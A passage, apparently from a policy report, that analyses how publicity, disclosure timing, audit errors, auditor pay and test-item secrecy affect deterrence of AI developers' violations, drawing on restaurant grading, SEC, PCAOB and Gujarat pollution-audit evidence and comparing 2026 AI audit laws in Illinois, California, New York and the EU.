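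Huang's figures also show how easily an agency can reduce publicity. OSHA issued 516 press releases in the 2016 fiscal year and 222 in 2017, although the number of inspections hardly changed. For developers to expect publicity as part of the penalty, the disclosure policy must require the inspector to publish.

### Grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for many years before January 1998, when it began issuing a card with a letter grade after each inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The date when display of the card became compulsory varied by city within the county, so they could compare restaurants under different rules.

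Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its inspection score. Afterwards, an A grade brought a restaurant 5 per cent more revenue than a B. Inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent because of the cards, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent.

Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens, or inspectors who had become reluctant to hurt a business with a low grade. Jin and Leslie used the fall in hospital admissions to argue that the kitchens were cleaner. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grade cards arrived, and that illness fell across the region as the outbreak passed. Jin and Leslie's method showed the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

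In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They concede that the fall is not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene there too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) question whether one county's cards could have had such a large and immediate effect on the whole region. Without a clear health result, the higher scores are no longer good evidence of cleaner kitchens. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue result, so it is still evidence that publicity can act as a penalty.

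The evidence from New York is more encouraging. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports that salmonella infections fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state after the city introduced grades. As in Los Angeles, something else happening in the city at the time could explain part of the fall.

Lenient inspectors could cancel the benefit of publicity. With a penalty of 6, one audit deters all six developers only if audits catch at least 86 per cent of violations. If inspectors hesitate to report violations because the reports would be published, and the detection probability falls below 64 per cent, the threshold for deterrence is higher than it was without publicity.

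A single grade also works poorly when customers want different things. Phillip Leslie gave the example of a report card for health insurers (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Some customers want the lowest cost and others the best care, so one grade would serve neither group well, and insurers might still work towards it. A single safety grade for an AI developer would have the same fault, because a hospital and a games studio need to know about different risks.

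### Letters to listed companies

Restaurant cards reduce an inspection to a single letter grade. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided instead to publish all the correspondence around its comment letters.

IESE Business School's *The supervision of listed companies* (2018) describes a study by Duro, Heese and Ormazabal on the effect of making review letters public. They compared 3,292 private reviews with 7,923 public ones between 1998 and 2013, and measured how strongly a company's share price reacted to unexpected earnings. A stronger reaction suggests that investors find the earnings figures more believable. The reaction became stronger after the letters were public, particularly in companies with many institutional investors and after more substantive reviews.

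Share prices are an indirect measure of honest accounting, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had tightened the rules for auditors shortly before the change. But the Act alone wouldn't explain why the reaction was stronger after more substantive reviews. The larger response among institutional investors suggests that detailed findings need expert readers. AI audit reports may need a similar audience, such as insurers or large business customers who can pay someone to read them.

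The evidence on how publication affected the SEC itself is mixed. Its letters became shorter and covered fewer topics, even though its staff grew, and IESE Business School reports no conclusive evidence of better supervision. Boston College's *Greater SEC transparency leads to better enforcement and worthier shareholder suits* (2021) describes another study, in which the SEC sent more letters after the change and better targeted companies that later had to correct their accounts. Both can be true, since an agency that chooses its targets better may need to raise fewer questions with each. But the letters could also be shorter because staff avoid points they would find hard to defend in public.

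### Twelve months to repair

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. Its reports have two parts. The board publishes the defects it finds in a sample of past audits, but keeps private any criticisms of a firm's quality control (the procedures it uses to make sure its audits are sound) that the firm fixes within twelve months.

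This rule lets a developer avoid publicity by correcting the violation. That gives it a strong reason to correct violations, but weakens its reason to avoid them in the first place. Suppose an AI developer would lose 2 from publicity and can correct a violation for 0.5. Once caught, it pays for the correction, so the rule adds only 0.5 to the penalty instead of 2. The deterrence threshold is then 0.202, well above the 0.159 that certain publication would achieve.

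Studies that Marinovic and Szydlowski cite suggest that critical inspections can hurt audit firms' business. Acito and colleagues (2017) found that firms with deficiencies were more likely to lose clients, Boone and colleagues (2014) that their fees grew more slowly, and Aobdia and Shroff (2017) that they lost market share. These results concern deficiencies in general, so they don't establish how many repairs the twelve-month rule prompts. The delay is also not strictly fixed at twelve months, because the board and the firm negotiate after the deadline over whether the remedy is good enough.

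The rule remains part of the Act in 2026, and the board can't repeal it. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), the House of Representatives passed a bill in 2025 that would have eliminated the board itself, but the Senate removed the provision.

A new standard for audit firms' quality control takes effect on 15 December 2026. In June the PCAOB proposed loosening it, for example by requiring firms to keep the relevant records for five years instead of seven. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board to Scrutinize Firms’ Uptake of Quality Safeguards* (2026) reports that the board's chair wants to start checking how firms apply the standard as early as 2027. The PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* makes the case for centring inspections on quality control. Doing so could help the board find the causes of bad audits earlier. But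 it would also move the board's attention from defects it publishes to defects it may have to keep private, so the public might learn less from the same number of inspections.

### Publishing how good the auditor is

The board's criticisms concern auditors, not the companies they audit. An AI inspectorate that relies on outside auditing firms would also have to decide what to publish about them. Publicity about auditors can work differently from publicity about companies, because an auditor's reputation affects both its own effort and how the companies it audits behave.

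In Marinovic and Szydlowski's model, an auditor is either good and catches every violation, or ordinary and catches violations only if it makes a costly effort. Let x be the probability, in the public's view, that the auditor is good. Companies violate more when they expect to get away with it, so if nobody expects an ordinary auditor to make an effort, the level of violations is 1 − x. A missed violation may later cause a visible failure, which proves that the auditor is ordinary, and it can then no longer charge for its work.

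The auditor's fee reflects the failures that clients expect the auditor to prevent, and is proportional to 1 − (1 − x)². The auditor's incentive to make an effort is the level of violations that effort could catch, multiplied by what the auditor would lose from a visible failure. The table simplifies the model by counting only the current fee as the loss.

| Probability that the auditor is good | Level of violations | Fee at stake | Incentive to make an effort |
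|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

An auditor has the strongest incentive to make an effort when its reputation is middling. An auditor with a poor reputation has little to lose. One with an excellent reputation has a lot to lose, but companies are so wary of it that they commit few violations for it to miss. The full model, which also counts future fees, has the same pattern when effort is moderately burdensome. If effort is only a slight burden, even an auditor with a poor reputation makes some, and if it is a very heavy burden, no ordinary auditor makes any.

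Now suppose the regulator proves on a fixed date whether the auditor is good. From then on x is 0 or 1, and an ordinary auditor makes no effort at either value. It also has less reason to make an effort beforehand, since it will lose its reputation on that date anyway. If x was 0.5, the level of violations becomes 0 under a good auditor and 1 under an ordinary one, an average of 0.5. Without the disclosure, an ordinary auditor whose effort caught 30 per cent of violations would have held the level at 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. In a 2018 draft, Marinovic and Szydlowski show that disclosing at once or after a fixed delay is worse than never disclosing when reputation would otherwise motivate the auditor.

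Publishing audit records after a random delay can work better than never publishing them. Suppose an auditor is good with probability 0.2, and in each period the regulator has a 30 per cent chance of exposing it if it is ordinary. After one period without exposure, the probability that it is good rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.26, and after two to 0.34. An auditor that would have made no effort at 0.2 may now have a reputation worth protecting. If the regulator exposes it, little is lost, because it wasn't making an effort anyway.

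The regulator should instead release only good news about auditors near the top of the middle range, again after a random delay. If an auditor is good with probability 0.7 and the regulator has a 30 per cent chance of confirming this in each period, one period without confirmation lowers the probability to 0.62. The auditor then takes longer to reach the point where it can relax. The regulator should publish nothing about auditors with the best reputations, because the prospect of being left alone encourages effort earlier. The draft proves these results for low rates of disclosure and supports them with numerical solutions for higher rates.

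A regulator can hardly withhold a damning report until a randomly chosen date. Marinovic and Szydlowski suggest that it could instead choose what evidence to look for, seeking proof of weakness in poorly regarded auditors and proof of quality in well-regarded ones. The date on which such an investigation succeeds is uncertain without any deliberate delay. The published version of their paper adds noisy information as another alternative to delay. If a rating is right only 70 per cent of the time, an auditor whose reputation started at 0.5 moves to 0.7 or 0.3, and stays in the range where reputation matters.

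The model has only one auditor, so it leaves out the value of identifying good auditors when clients can switch to them. It also assumes that an auditor's quality never changes, so it can't show whether the twelve-month rule leads firms to repair their quality control. The model doesn't support hiding the violations an auditor missed, since an ordinary auditor in it makes an effort only because the public sees the failures that follow.

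The regulator must also decide whether to name a firm or a person. Since 2017, American audit reports have had to name the partner in charge. Basu and Shekhar (2022), in *What's in a Name?*, show that naming partners gives each one a stronger reason to protect their own reputation but a weaker reason to monitor colleagues, so audit quality may fall when the rule begins.

### Reasons to publish promptly

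Marinovic and Szydlowski conclude that a regulator should expose weak auditors less aggressively when violations do more harm, because the threat of a visible failure then gives auditors a stronger incentive. That advice fits badly where the public can protect itself. A hospital that learns of a dangerous fault in a model can stop using the model, and each month of secrecy exposes its patients to more risk. Such users need the warning even if publication weakens incentives later.

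Delay can also damage trust in the inspector. If people discover that it knew about a dangerous fault for a year, they have reason to doubt the developers it hasn't criticised. Publishing clean audits at once and violations later doesn't solve this problem, because readers will suspect any developer whose clean report hasn't appeared. Los Angeles restaurants faced similar suspicion in cities where displaying the grade card was voluntary. Their hygiene scores improved almost as much as where display was compulsory, although they may also have expected display to become compulsory.

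Secrecy makes it harder to notice capture, in which an inspector comes to serve the companies it oversees. Between 2024 and 2025, the PCAOB's findings of deficiencies at the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, fell sharply. The CLS Blue Sky Blog estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that a fall this large would happen by chance. The cause could be better audits, a change in inspection methods, or political pressure on the regulator. Outsiders can't tell which because the PCAOB's internal processes aren't public.

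The board had published these findings, so publishing findings promptly isn't enough to reveal capture. Readers also need to know the audits' scope and method, and how much time the inspector spent on them. The inspector can usually publish these details without exposing a developer's secrets.

*Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) gives a reason to publish less precise results. It models a private certifier that might take bribes for a favourable result. Coarser certificates limit the bribes companies would pay, so a certifier that cares only moderately about its future can stay honest with them when it couldn't with precise ones. If the certifier cares enough about its future, full disclosure is still best for it. For AI audits, this supports publishing "passed" or "failed" instead of an exact score if developers pay their own auditors. It doesn't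 support hiding how the audit was done.

Publication can also alert other inspectors. Li (2024), in *Increased transparency can empower regulators to look more closely*, found that American facilities received 27 per cent more inspections once they had to disclose how they managed toxic chemicals. The increase was larger at facilities with worse records but no larger in communities where residents were likely to press for action, so regulators were apparently using the information themselves. A public audit finding about an AI developer could similarly reach a privacy or product safety agency that would never have seen the confidential file.

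### Choosing the date

Delay makes publicity a smaller penalty because developers care less about losses further in the future. Suppose each period is a quarter, the discount factor is 0.9, and a developer loses 2 when publicity occurs. The table shows that loss discounted to the time of the audit, and how many developers one audit can deter if the inspector publishes a list of the right length.

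| When the inspector publishes a violation | Cost of publicity, valued at the audit | Deterrence threshold | Developers that one audit can deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.00 | 0.159 | 6 |
| After one quarter | 1.80 | 0.163 | 6 |
| After four quarters | 1.31 | 0.176 | 5 |
| At random, with a one-in-four chance each quarter | 1.38 | 0.174 | 5 |
| Never, if the developer repairs it for 0.5 | 0.50 (the repair) | 0.202 | 4 |
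| Never | 0 | 0.222 | 4 |

Delaying publication by a quarter does little harm and leaves time to check a finding that might be false. A year's delay probably does more harm than the table shows, because by then the developer may have replaced the model and customers will be less interested in the report.

Immediate publication suits violations that put users at risk and decisions that nobody can undo. If a company skipped a safety test before releasing a model, testing the model later doesn't undo the decision to release it untested, so delaying publication to give the company time to fix the problem would only spare it the publicity.

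Waiting for repair makes more sense for a lasting weakness that publication could make worse. Thieves can learn where to look from a report that a developer protects its weights poorly. The inspector can announce at once that the developer violated the security rule, if the announcement alone wouldn't help thieves much, and hold back the technical details until the problem is fixed. This keeps most of the penalty and avoids the main drawback of the twelve-month rule, under which a prompt repair removes the publicity altogether. The inspector can also promise to publish the repair, to give the developer a reason to hurry.

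A fixed delay lets anyone notice when a report is late. If the policy requires the inspector to publish every audit within three months, whether or not it found problems, the inspector can't withhold a finding unnoticed. When a developer contests a finding, the inspector may need to wait for the outcome, as the PCAOB does with its disciplinary cases. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* notes that those cases stay confidential until the parties settle or the decision is final. A developer can then delay publication by contesting every finding, so the policy should set a deadline for the inspector to publish a contested finding and mark it as disputed.

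Random delay is useful in far fewer cases. For a developer's violation, it deters about as well as a fixed one-year delay, and readers can't tell whether an unpublished report is awaiting its release date or has been suppressed. If it is used at all, it should be for assessments of an auditing firm's quality, and only where no better firm could take over the work. The regulator could draw the release date by lot and deposit it under seal, as with an audit lottery.

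## Allowing for audits that are wrong or that developers learn to pass

A developer that contests a finding may be right, because an auditor can misread a security log or blame a model for a fault in the auditor's own testing software. The running example has so far left out such mistakes. The false finding rate e is the chance that an audit reports a violation when the developer has complied.

### How false findings weaken deterrence

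A developer that complies now loses pef per period on average, because the inspector audits it with probability p and wrongly penalises it in a share e of those audits. Violating is still worth g − pd(g + f). The two are equal at

p* = g / [d(g + f) − ef].

False findings at a rate of e = 0.1 raise the deterrence threshold from 0.222 to 1 / (4.5 − 0.4) = 0.244. Missed violations raise it more. With d = 0.5, the threshold is 0.4 without false findings and 0.476 with them.

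The denominator can also be written as dg + (d − e)f. A larger penalty therefore deters violations only to the extent that audits accuse violators more often than everyone else. If e equals d, an audit cannot distinguish violators from everyone else, and no penalty is large enough to deter violations.

An inspector that relies on publicity to deter six developers with one random audit has little room for such errors. Its audit probability of 0.167 is just above the threshold of 0.159 for a penalty of 6. If the false finding rate e is 0.1, the threshold rises to 1 / (6.3 − 0.6) = 0.175 and the same audit deters none of them. One audit deters all six only if the false finding rate is 5 per cent or less. Otherwise, the inspector has to publish a list of five developers and leave the sixth undeterred.

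An inspector that audits six complying developers at the threshold rate of 0.244 makes a false finding about once every seven periods.

Research on inspection games has only partly covered inspections that can both raise false alarms and miss violations. Von Stengel mentions work by Rinderle on inspections with both errors. According to Kolokoltsov and colleagues, Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus solved a game with both errors when the inspector can't adjust its plan along the way, but found only special solutions when it can.

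### What a clean audit or a finding proves

Suppose an inspector audits 60 developers and 10 of them are violating, about the same share as in the mixed equilibrium. With d = 0.9 and e = 0.1, it catches nine violators and wrongly accuses five of the other 50. Only nine of its 14 findings are correct. Of the 46 clean audits, one missed a violation.

| Detection probability | False finding rate | Chance of a violation after a clean audit | Chance of a violation after a finding |
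|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 9% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10% | 50% |

The reliability of a finding also depends on how common violations are. If only one developer in 50 violates, a finding with d = 0.9 and e = 0.1 is correct 16 per cent of the time. A customer who drops a developer after one finding, or an inspector who moves the developer to a strict group, is then probably punishing an innocent company.

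### Repeating an audit with the same blind spot

Further audits can make up for an unreliable one if they make different mistakes. If each audit has a 50 per cent chance of finding a lasting violation, and the audits miss it independently, three clean audits reduce the chance that the developer is in violation from 17 to 2 per cent.

Now suppose the method always finds half of the possible violations and never finds the other half. The average detection probability is still 0.5, and the first clean audit still reduces the chance of a violation to 9 per cent. The second and third don't reduce it further, because they miss the same violations as the first. Auditors who use the same checklist or have the same limited access can miss the same violations even if they work for different firms. Rotating inspectors helps only if the new inspector examines something the old one didn't.

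The average also overstates how well such audits deter violations. An audit rate of 0.2 is enough to deter violations that the method always finds, but no audit rate deters the rest. An inspector with money for another audit should therefore use a different method for it.

The terms of an audit can create a blind spot. Georgetown Law (2026) argues that settlements between American regulators and technology companies typically put compliance procedures ahead of substantive changes. Companies can then commission expensive audits without addressing the causes of the harm they do.

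Repeated audits also give an inspector more chances to accuse an honest company. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate an auditor that compares a company's reported figures with the true ones and allows for chance differences. If each audit has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, an honest company has a 19 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over four audits. The auditor can reduce this to 5 per cent by requiring a larger difference in each audit, but it may then take longer to notice real misreporting. An inspector should therefore set its standard of proof for the whole series of audits.

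### Appeals

In one form of appeal, a second auditor examines every finding, and the developer is penalised only if both auditors agree. If the second auditor is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the false finding rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the detection probability from 0.9 to 0.81. With a penalty of 4, the threshold rises only from 0.244 to 0.249, so the appeal barely weakens deterrence, and 94 per cent of the findings that both auditors support are correct. But if the second auditor uses the same flawed test, it will confirm the first auditor's mistakes.

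This appeal doesn't help the inspector that relies on one audit and publicity, because with a penalty of 6 the threshold after the appeal is 0.178, which is still too high. The reviewer has to be better at recognising real violations. If the reviewer clears nine in ten innocent developers and fewer than 4 per cent of violators, one audit again deters all six. If publication has to wait a quarter for the result of the appeal, the 4 per cent limit falls to 1 per cent. An inspector with so little margin would do better to find the money for a second audit.

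### Corrections and expiry

Developers appeal against findings but not against clean audits, so appeals reveal only one kind of error. When an accident or a whistleblower later shows that an audit missed a violation, the inspector should correct the clean result as well. It can then use overturned findings to help estimate e and overturned clean audits to help estimate d.

Corrections have to reach everyone who received the original result. Rivals may have used that result to judge how strict the inspector is, and the next inspector may have used it to decide whom to audit. The inspector should mark the old entry as overturned instead of deleting it, because otherwise nobody can work out how often the inspector makes mistakes.

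An inspector without commitment may respond to corrections by auditing too little. If nobody corrects its false findings and it earns the usual reward of 1 for each, the equilibrium violation rate is 0.118. If each false finding instead brings a payoff of -1 from embarrassment, auditing is less attractive and the violation rate rises to 0.211. A fixed audit rule prevents this because the inspector can't avoid embarrassment by auditing less.

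Audit results also become less informative as developers change. Suppose that each quarter a developer has a one-in-five chance of changing its systems or staff so much that its last audit is no longer informative. With d = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the chance of a violation after a clean audit rises from 2 per cent to 11 per cent after one year and 14 per cent after two. After a finding, it falls from 64 per cent to 36 and then 25 per cent over the same periods. A clean result should therefore expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the developer replaces the system that the inspector examined.

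Findings also need an expiry date, because false ones accumulate. At an audit probability of 0.244, a developer that always complies has a 9 per cent chance of at least one false finding within four periods and 39 per cent within twenty. But Özdoğan and Barlo's results suggest that a regulator needs its old detections to remain visible. The policy can meet both needs if an expired finding no longer counts against the developer but stays in the archive as evidence that the inspector was active.

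### Auditors paid by the plants they audited

Audits can be wrong because of more than honest error. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors had a financial reason to miss violations. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they hire and pay. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

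*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a reform on 473 plants, run with the state regulator. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The researchers assigned auditors to the others at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of these auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

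The engineers also checked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors had reported 73 per cent of plants as just inside the limit, while the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

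The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining.

These results imply that the reform raised the detection probability from roughly 35 per cent to about 86 per cent, assuming that the violations auditors reported were real. The first figure follows because, under the old system, about 44 per cent of readings were over the limit but auditors reported only about 16 per cent of readings as over it. In the running example, a change of this size lowers the deterrence threshold from 0.571 to 0.233.

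About six months after the last audits, plants under the reform also polluted less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowers it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings are genuine. The extra inspections in India described earlier took place alongside this reform and did not significantly reduce average emissions, so more accurate audits seem to have reduced pollution more than extra inspections did.

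The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the researchers introduced the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checked the auditor's work, and auditors known for leniency would still get more work if plants chose their own auditors. An AI inspectorate that copied only one part could therefore expect less than the full effect.

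### Paying auditors who find nothing

Under the Gujarat reform, auditors received their fee whether or not they found violations. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a computer model to show why paying AI auditors only for the violations they find can fail. In the model, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies tend to copy whoever is doing best. An auditor can invest in good tools and lose 1 before any reward, or go without them and break even. Companies see its choice before deciding whether to develop their systems safely.

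If auditors are paid a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, a good auditor deters the companies it audits, so it catches none and loses its investment. Auditors then learn not to invest, and companies go back to unsafe development. The inspector in the running example has the same problem when it can't commit to auditing, because compliance removes its reason to audit.

Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from any that missed unsafe conduct. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor whose companies behave safely earns 0.2. An auditor without tools lets unsafe companies through and ends up with nothing. In the simulation, auditors often invest under this scheme and companies often behave safely. The scheme works less well when companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, because even a good auditor catches only 60 per cent of them and so loses its payment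 too often.

The government also needs its own way to find what auditors missed, since otherwise it never takes any money back. The benefits weakened when Bova et al. reduced the number of AI companies to about ten, which is closer to the six in the running example. An auditor that loses money only for missed violations may report doubtful ones to be safe. Paying for accuracy, as in Gujarat, gives it less reason to do so.

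### Violations that change after a sanction

Better-paid auditors may still fall behind if companies adapt. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that can alter a violation after a sanction, so that the regulator has to detect it again. The paper does not include a simulation or a study of real firms. In the model, the firm either complies from the start, does harm until the regulator recognises it, or keeps redesigning the violation.

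A small extension of the running example differs from their model but produces the same three outcomes. In this extension, the inspector commits to its audit rate, the developer's discount factor is 0.9, and a redesign costs 2.

| Audit probability | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.131 | Violates, and redesigns the violation each time the inspector finds it |
| 0.131 to 0.222 | Violates until the inspector finds it, then stops |
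| Above 0.222 | Complies from the start |

Raising the audit probability from 0.05 to 0.12 increases the inspector's cases across six developers from 0.27 to 0.65 per period. Yet each developer still commits an undetected violation in 89 per cent of periods, down from 96 per cent. Jin and colleagues likewise find that extra monitoring may only add to the regulator's workload until the regulator's investment passes a certain level.

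That level rises if the firm can use AI to redesign more cheaply. In the example, halving the cost of a redesign to 1 raises the first boundary from 0.131 to 0.169, so an audit probability of 0.15 would no longer stop a developer after its first sanction.

False alarms matter more when people have to review what an automated monitor flags. Suppose a monitor screens 600 records a week, of which six contain violations. It flags 90 per cent of the violations and 10 per cent of the other records, about 65 in all, but staff can review only 20 of them. They find 1.7 violations on average. Flagging every violation would raise this only to 1.8, whereas wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the other records instead of 10 would raise it to 5.4. Jin and colleagues conclude that when review capacity is short, the false positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

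### Simulated firms that learn the rules

A company may also learn where the limit lies without ever breaking the rule. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* simulates markets of 80 firms over 240 periods under rules that are either vague or easy for a computer to apply. The firms are simple learning programs that choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it. The author assumed the costs and harms of each strategy.

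With clearer rules, the share of firms just inside the limit rose from 37 to 41 per cent. The share that the regulator measured as just inside it rose more, from 28 to 40 per cent, because clearer rules also made the measurements more precise. An inspector that sees more results just inside a limit should therefore not assume that the whole increase comes from developers moving towards it.

The simulation also tested a defence that combined less predictable audits with a check triggered by signs of harm to consumers. With the same expected number of audits, the defence reduced the harm score from 0.202 to 0.177. Most of the reduction came from the harm check. In a smaller set of runs, removing this check raised the score from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the unpredictable part raised it only to 0.179. A third more audits without either measure gave a score of 0.196. A drawback of the defence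 was that the regulator intervened more than twice as often.

Burnat and Davidson simulate a narrower problem, in which a company reports figures over twelve rounds and an auditor checks some of them. They specify how both sides behave, without learning or payoffs, and record what the audits detect. Choosing the audit dates at random didn't help when the company could see the dates, because it reported honestly only in the audited rounds. When the auditor kept the dates private, its audits began to detect the misreporting. The auditor could also reject reports based on too little data, or audit more often after a suspicious result, but these measures addressed different weaknesses.

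### Revealing the standard, the method or the test items

An inspector can tell developers three things about a test: the standard they have to meet, the method, and the specific questions or tasks (test items). Disclosing each gives developers a different opportunity to meet the standard, or to pass the test without meeting it.

| What the inspector reveals | Use to an honest developer | Main risk | When to reveal it |
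|---|---|---|---|
| The standard | It knows what to do | Developers stay barely inside the limit | Before the audit |
| The method | It can keep the right evidence | Developers neglect what the method can't detect | In outline before, in more detail afterwards |
| The test items | It can show that a result is wrong | Developers prepare for those items only | After the inspector has stopped using them |

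Keeping the standard secret has an effect similar to that of false findings. If a careful developer unknowingly breaks an unclear rule 10 per cent of the time and audits find 90 per cent of such violations, it faces a penalty in 9 per cent of its audits. This raises the threshold from 0.222 to 0.242 without benefiting the inspector.

Disclosing the method usually does more good than harm. Readers need to know the method to judge what a clean audit proves. With two audits for six developers, the inspector can still deter them if its detection probability falls from 0.9 to as low as 0.6. In Gujarat, auditors knew how the engineers would measure pollution and that the engineers would repeat one reading in five, but not which one. Revealing the method did little harm there because the engineers measured the pollution itself.

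Test items are different because they are only a sample of what the rule covers. Suppose developers who know the items prepare only for those, and the detection probability falls to 0.3. The threshold is then 0.667, so the inspector needs four audits per period for six developers instead of 1.3. A clean audit still leaves a 12 per cent chance of a violation. This risk disappears if a developer can pass an item only by doing what the rule requires. For example, a company that must encrypt its stored weights gains nothing from knowing that the auditor will check whether they are encrypted.

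Appeals make it harder to keep test items secret, because a developer can't contest a failed test without knowing what it failed. The inspector can show the developer only the items behind the finding, let an independent reviewer see the rest in confidence, and then replace the items it has shown. The inspector needs new items anyway, because a company's staff can see what an auditor asks for during an overt audit. If the new items test the same rule in a different way, successive audits are also less likely to share a blind spot.

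## Judging the current rules for AI audits

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers when it enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York already had reporting duties for large developers, and that Illinois goes further by requiring each of them to hire an independent auditor every year. The first audits are due in 2028, so nobody yet knows how well they will work, but research on inspection can show where this law and its counterparts are likely to fail.

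### What the laws require

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A developer is large if it trains models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, including its plans for protecting unreleased weights and managing risks from internal use. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* report that the law takes effect at the start of 2027. Developers must register with the state by then, but the audits begin a year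 later.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published frameworks but no audits. In September the state added two laws about auditors. The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for recognising organisations that assess AI risks. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls this a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments, but no developer has to hire such an organisation under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The second, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they must give their report to the audited company but don't have to give it to anyone else.

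The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of its ten sections is devoted to audits. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Attorney General also announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026. A new research centre at Binghamton University comes closest to being an inspector. According to Infobae, it has $55 million in donations and capital, and will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review developers' frameworks.

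The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets a public body, the European Commission's AI Office, inspect general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, either when a developer's documents don't settle whether the developer complied or to investigate serious risks across the Union.

| | Illinois | California | New York | European Union |
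|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | A private auditor that the developer hires | A registered private auditor, if the developer wants one | No required audit; a state centre will evaluate systems | The AI Office or experts it appoints |
| How often | Every year from 2028 | No set frequency | No set frequency | When the AI Office decides |
| Who receives the full report | The developer | The developer | No rule | The AI Office |
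| What the public receives | A summary and a redacted report | Details of the auditor and its methods, but no results | Developers' own frameworks and model reports | No duty to publish evaluations |
| How long the records last | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | At least 10 years, with the auditor | No rule for evaluations | No set period for evaluations |
| What follows a finding | The Attorney General may sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No set consequence | Fines for breaking the act of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Orders up to withdrawal of the model; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

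The next table compares what developers, later auditors and the public can learn under these rules.

| | Illinois | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers see the audit rate? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can a developer predict the date? | Yes, it arranges the audit | Yes, it arranges the audit | No rule | Partly, since requests for documents usually come first |
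| Does a clean audit leave a public record? | Yes | No | No rule | No rule |
| Does the next auditor see the file? | The last report, but perhaps not the evidence | No rule | No rule | Yes, the same office holds it |
| Do rivals and the public see results? | Yes, with redactions | No | No rule | No rule |

### A certain audit and an uncertain lawsuit

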